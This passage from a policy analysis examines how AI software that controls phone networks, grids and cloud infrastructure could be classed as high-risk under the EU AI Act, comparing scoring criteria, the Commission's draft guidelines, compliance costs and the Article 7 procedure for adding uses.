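| Autonomy of the software | 0 (advisory) to 2 (autonomous) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
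| Difficulty of undoing it | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pattern of recent decisions | 0 (normal) to 2 (contradictory, or a burst) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 21 at most | | **13, critical** | **7, medium** |

The emergency cell only just reaches the critical band. If the operator had recorded that the cell could wake immediately, the total would be 12. The service points also depend on "slices", the parts of a network that an operator reserves for particular uses. Without slices, every cell counts as serving ordinary mobile data, so the same decision would score 10.

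None of the six criteria measures whether users have an alternative. A city cell with an emergency slice and ten overlapping neighbours would also score 13, even though switching it off might leave nobody without service.

Scoring each decision separately creates a bigger problem. Suppose the software halves the transmission power of 5,000 ordinary cells, one after another. Each decision scores 7, so all of them stay in the medium band. Phones at the edge of coverage could lose their signal all over the country, and the neighbouring cells that might have reached them would also be at half power.

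The criterion for recent decisions does not catch this, because it checks each cell separately. It adds points when the same software keeps changing the same setting on one cell, or when several programs change that cell within a short time. It therefore counts 5,000 first changes to 5,000 different cells as normal.

A single command to the whole network would get 4 points for scope instead of 1, raising the total to 10 and putting it in the high band. A supplier could therefore bring its software down to medium by sending the same instruction as 5,000 separate commands. An operator could prevent this by counting the cells that the software has changed in the past 15 minutes and raising the points for scope as the number grows. Sharma's design allows such changes because operators can set their own weights and thresholds. But Sharma reports no test on a live network, and warns that small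 changes in the weights can move a decision from one band to another.

Sharma designed the score to sort decisions while a network is running, but a supplier needs to know a product's legal class before selling it. A regulator could adapt the score by rating each product on the worst decision its permissions allow. An energy-saving product that could switch off emergency cells throughout a network would score 4 + 3 + 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 16, even if its usual decisions were cautious. This method would measure how much a product could control, as Britain's planned threshold for electricity demand would.

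### Five systems compared

The next table applies the five questions to five systems. The energy saver controls thousands of cells, including some that are the only cell in their area. The address-record manager does the job of the AWS automation that left a database without an address in October 2025. AWS does not describe that automation as AI, so the table assumes an AI system with the same task.

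| | Trouble-ticket tool | Advisory demand forecast | Energy saver | Address-record manager | Grid-imbalance forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts or advises? | Sorts fault reports for staff | Advises | Acts | Acts | Advises, but traders' software may act on it |
| Reach | One repair queue | One operator's plans | Thousands of cells | Every service that uses the database | A whole grid region |
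| Dependent services | Repairs | Electricity, through planners' decisions | Emergency calls | Whatever customers run on it | Electricity |
| Undoing a mistake | Staff move the ticket | Staff correct the plan | Cells wake in minutes if commands still reach them | Repair by hand, which took AWS almost three hours | New forecast after 15 minutes, but trades stand |
| Shared software | Possibly many operators | Possibly many operators | Possibly many operators | One operator, many customers | One forecast, many companies |
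| **Five criteria** | Not met | Not met | Met | Met if safety services use the database | Not met while people or separate controls check the result |
| **Draft guidelines** | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | No matching example, probably not high-risk | Not high-risk |

The European Commission excludes the ticketing tool and the demand forecast because they have no direct safety function. The five criteria also exclude them, but because a person decides what to do with their output. If a grid operator let the forecast start and stop power plants by itself, the criteria would require a new assessment.

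The criteria and the draft classify the energy saver differently, and the draft treats it the same way as the ticketing tool. Under the criteria, the supplier could still keep it out of the class by adding a separate program, which the energy saver could not alter, to block any command to switch off an area's last cell. The energy saver could then no longer take away anyone's only signal. Unlike the draft, the criteria would give the supplier a reason to make the product safer in this way.

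The address-record manager is the hardest to classify. The Commission's draft counts domain name services and cloud platforms as digital infrastructure, but none of its examples closely resembles this system. The draft excludes "mere conduit" systems, which pass data along without deciding where it goes. The manager's whole job is to decide where requests go, so that exclusion does not apply. But it protects nothing from physical damage, so it performs none of the draft's six safety functions.

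The five criteria do not give a simple answer for the manager either. It has more reach than any other system in the table, but whether anyone's safety depends on it varies with the customers. If an ambulance service started running its dispatch software on the same database, the manager would meet the criteria without any change to its code.

Both the draft and the criteria leave the grid-imbalance forecaster out of the high-risk class, but the criteria do so only as long as people and separate reserves can keep a wrong forecast from disrupting the grid. The forecaster would become high risk if batteries across the region charged and discharged automatically based on its output and could together overwhelm the reserves.

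The criteria would also miss some real failures, such as the one at Amazon's shopping site that followed an AI tool's bad advice. Each of the protective controls in Virginia's data centres could also have met the criteria, because the fifth question covers shared software but not different software that reacts in the same way.

### Too many alarms

An operator that used the criteria to check commands as well as to classify software would have to deal with false alarms. Almost any public cell can carry an emergency call. If the operator gave every cell the 4 points for emergency service, every nightly command from the energy saver to switch off a cell would fall in the critical band.

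A more selective check would use a coverage map. Suppose the software proposes to switch off 5,000 cells in a night, and two of those commands would remove a village's last signal. A check that is right 99% of the time would probably catch both, but it would also flag about 50 harmless commands, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Staff who see 50 false alarms a night may start to dismiss alarms, much as Nokia's staff did during Optus's outage.

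An operator can tolerate most of these alarms if the response is automatic and cheap. Leaving 50 extra cells on overnight wastes some electricity but endangers nobody. An engineer would then only need to look for patterns the next morning.

A false alarm in the legal classification is more serious, because a supplier would bear heavy duties for years over a product that could do little harm. This is a reason to let suppliers show that a safeguard works, as with the block on switching off the last cell, and to reassess a product when its design changes.

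### Who would measure reach

The supplier knows which commands its software can send and the operator knows where the cells overlap, but perhaps neither knows which software a rival network uses. Both also have a reason to choose the measurement that makes the risk look lowest, a problem that Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking.

They point out that the European Commission has not published a method for calculating risk, in either its impact assessment for the Act or its later guidelines, and that a probability means little until someone defines the event. Even a 40% chance of rain can mean several things. A supplier could exploit this ambiguity. Suppose the energy saver switches off 5,000 cells a night, which takes about 1.8 million commands a year, and one command in a million is harmful. The supplier could truthfully report the risk as either "one in a million" or "almost two a year".

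Companies could also make their software's reach look smaller by selling the same model under several brand names or by splitting it into smaller copies, much as power plant owners can split their control systems to stay below NERC's thresholds. A regulator could catch this by counting together all copies that take updates from the same source, using supplier registers like those banks keep.

Fixed questions with public answers would leave less discretion in classifying a system. Canada has required something similar since 2019 for federal projects that automate decisions about people. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, officials must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about how they reduce it, and the answers determine which of four levels the project falls under. The highest level requires outside reviewers and a new certification every year. The government publishes the results and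 can suspend a project that ignores the process.

An infrastructure regulator could copy the fixed questions more easily than the practice of publishing the answers, because a public list of villages that depend on a single transmitter, with the software that controls each transmitter, would help an attacker. The regulator could instead receive the answers in confidence and check a sample by asking operators to demonstrate what their software can reach.

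In the EU, that regulator would usually be national. The July 2026 amendment gave the European Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of some AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but the European Parliament and Council excluded the critical infrastructure uses in Annex III from this. If one supplier's energy saver ran in 15 countries, up to 15 authorities could each see only part of its reach unless they pooled their figures.

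### What the duties would cost

The European Commission estimates the extra compliance cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system (reported in Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). The higher figure equals about a day and a half of savings for an operator that saves €10 million a year on electricity, but about two years of savings for a water company whose pump controller saves €20,000 a year.

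The supplier rather than the buyer would normally pay for most of this work, and could spread the cost across its customers. If 40 small water companies bought the same controller, €40,400 would come to about €1,000 each. A company that wrote its own software would pay the full amount. The July 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized suppliers use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size.

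The estimate may be too low for infrastructure, since FERC expects a small American grid company to pay about that much for just a few additional security controls.

Delay could cost far more than paperwork. A six-month delay would cost the large operator €5 million, more than 120 times the Commission's higher figure. Industry's complaint about the burden is therefore most plausible when it is about delay. Regulators could reduce the cost of delay by letting an operator use the software under tight limits, for example on 50 cells with good overlap, while the assessment continues.

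### Changing the final guidelines

The European Commission could adopt some of these criteria without new legislation by revising its draft before finalizing it. It could restore the failure test for infrastructure, define a "direct" link by time or by the absence of a human decision, and distinguish network optimizers that act from tools that only help staff. The new Article 6(1b) would support restoring the failure test.

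The guidelines could also cover reach. Point 2 of Annex III of the Act sets no threshold for it, so the Commission could not declare every optimizer with more than 5,000 cells high-risk. But it could treat wide reach as evidence that a failure would endanger people, because a harm that is unlikely in any one village is almost certain to occur in at least one of 600.

Using the guidelines is the quickest route, but it is limited. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) provide for further consultation before adoption with the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the Court of Justice later decided that a lost phone signal does not "endanger" anyone, the guidelines could not make the energy saver high-risk. They also could not add a new use to Annex III, because its list is exhaustive.

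### Adding a use to Annex III

Under Article 7, the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk systems through a delegated act. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets out two conditions: the AI systems must be for use in one of the eight areas that Annex III already covers, and they must pose a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues explain that this risk must be at least as great as that of the systems already on the list.

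An energy saver for a public phone network meets the first condition, because critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas. Whether it meets the second depends on which system already on the list it is compared with. Supporters would again choose software that prioritises emergency calls. Opponents would reply that this software affects emergencies every day, while an energy saver does so only when it makes a particular mistake.

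To assess the risk, the Commission must consider 11 criteria. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording of the last three.

| Criterion in Article 7(2) | A nationwide energy saver |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Saving energy, which weakens the case |
| Extent of use | Operators already run such software across whole countries |
| Nature and amount of data | Mainly traffic figures, a minor concern |
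| Autonomy, and whether a person can override it | Acts without approval, so people usually intervene afterwards |
| Harm already caused, or significant concerns about it | No documented injury, but relevant evidence from other outages |
| Possible extent of harm, including the number of people | Many failed emergency calls at once |
| Whether people depend on the outcome and cannot opt out | Callers with only one network have no choice |
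| Imbalance of power, or vulnerability | Callers do not know about the software, and some are ill or old |
| How easily people can correct or reverse the outcome | Cells wake quickly, but harm to health does not count as easily reversible |
| Benefits | Lower energy use and costs |
| Protection and redress under existing EU law | Operators already have security and emergency-call duties |

Purpose is only one of the 11, but it largely decides the outcome in the draft's infrastructure chapter. Four of the five candidate questions have a close equivalent in the table, and the exception is the one about shared software. Extent of use is similar, but it doesn't distinguish a product that is common because many independent firms make their own versions from a more dangerous one whose every copy takes the same update.

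Under the rule on reversibility, a supplier could not argue that an outage was harmless because engineers restored the network by morning, if someone's health had suffered in the meantime. People who would rather regulate the operator could rely on the last criterion, because the Commission has less reason to add a use if NIS2 and the emergency-call rules already prevent most of the danger. The weakest part of the case for adding it is the lack of documented harm, although the Act also accepts "significant concerns".

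A new entry could cover, for example, AI systems that change the settings of public phone networks without approval and could interrupt emergency calls. It would not have to describe the energy saver as a safety component, so it would avoid both the dispute over what "endangers" means and the new Article 6(1a), which only excludes pure optimizers from the category of safety components. Opponents could challenge the entry in court, because delegated acts may change only the non-essential elements of a law. They could argue that Parliament and the member states had just decided to keep optimizers out, and that the Commission cannot reverse that choice alone.

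The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission assesses the risk against the 11 criteria and consults experts from the member states.
2. It adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. They can reject the act but not rewrite it.
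4. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

It is unclear when the Commission can start using its Article 7 power. The Act grants the power for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. But artificialintelligenceact.eu lists Article 7 among the provisions that apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. If the Commission adopted a delegated act that day, the act could enter into force in early March 2028, or in early June if either institution extended the objection period. Many optimizers would be in service by then and could remain exempt.

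The Commission also cannot use Article 7 to create a lighter set of duties for systems of intermediate risk. It can only add uses to the high-risk list or remove them. The July 2026 amendment lets the Commission reduce some duties for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal protection, but it has no such power for infrastructure, even where NIS2 overlaps with the Act. Lawmakers would have to amend the Act itself to limit the duties for optimizers to logging, incident reporting and a tested way to undo changes.
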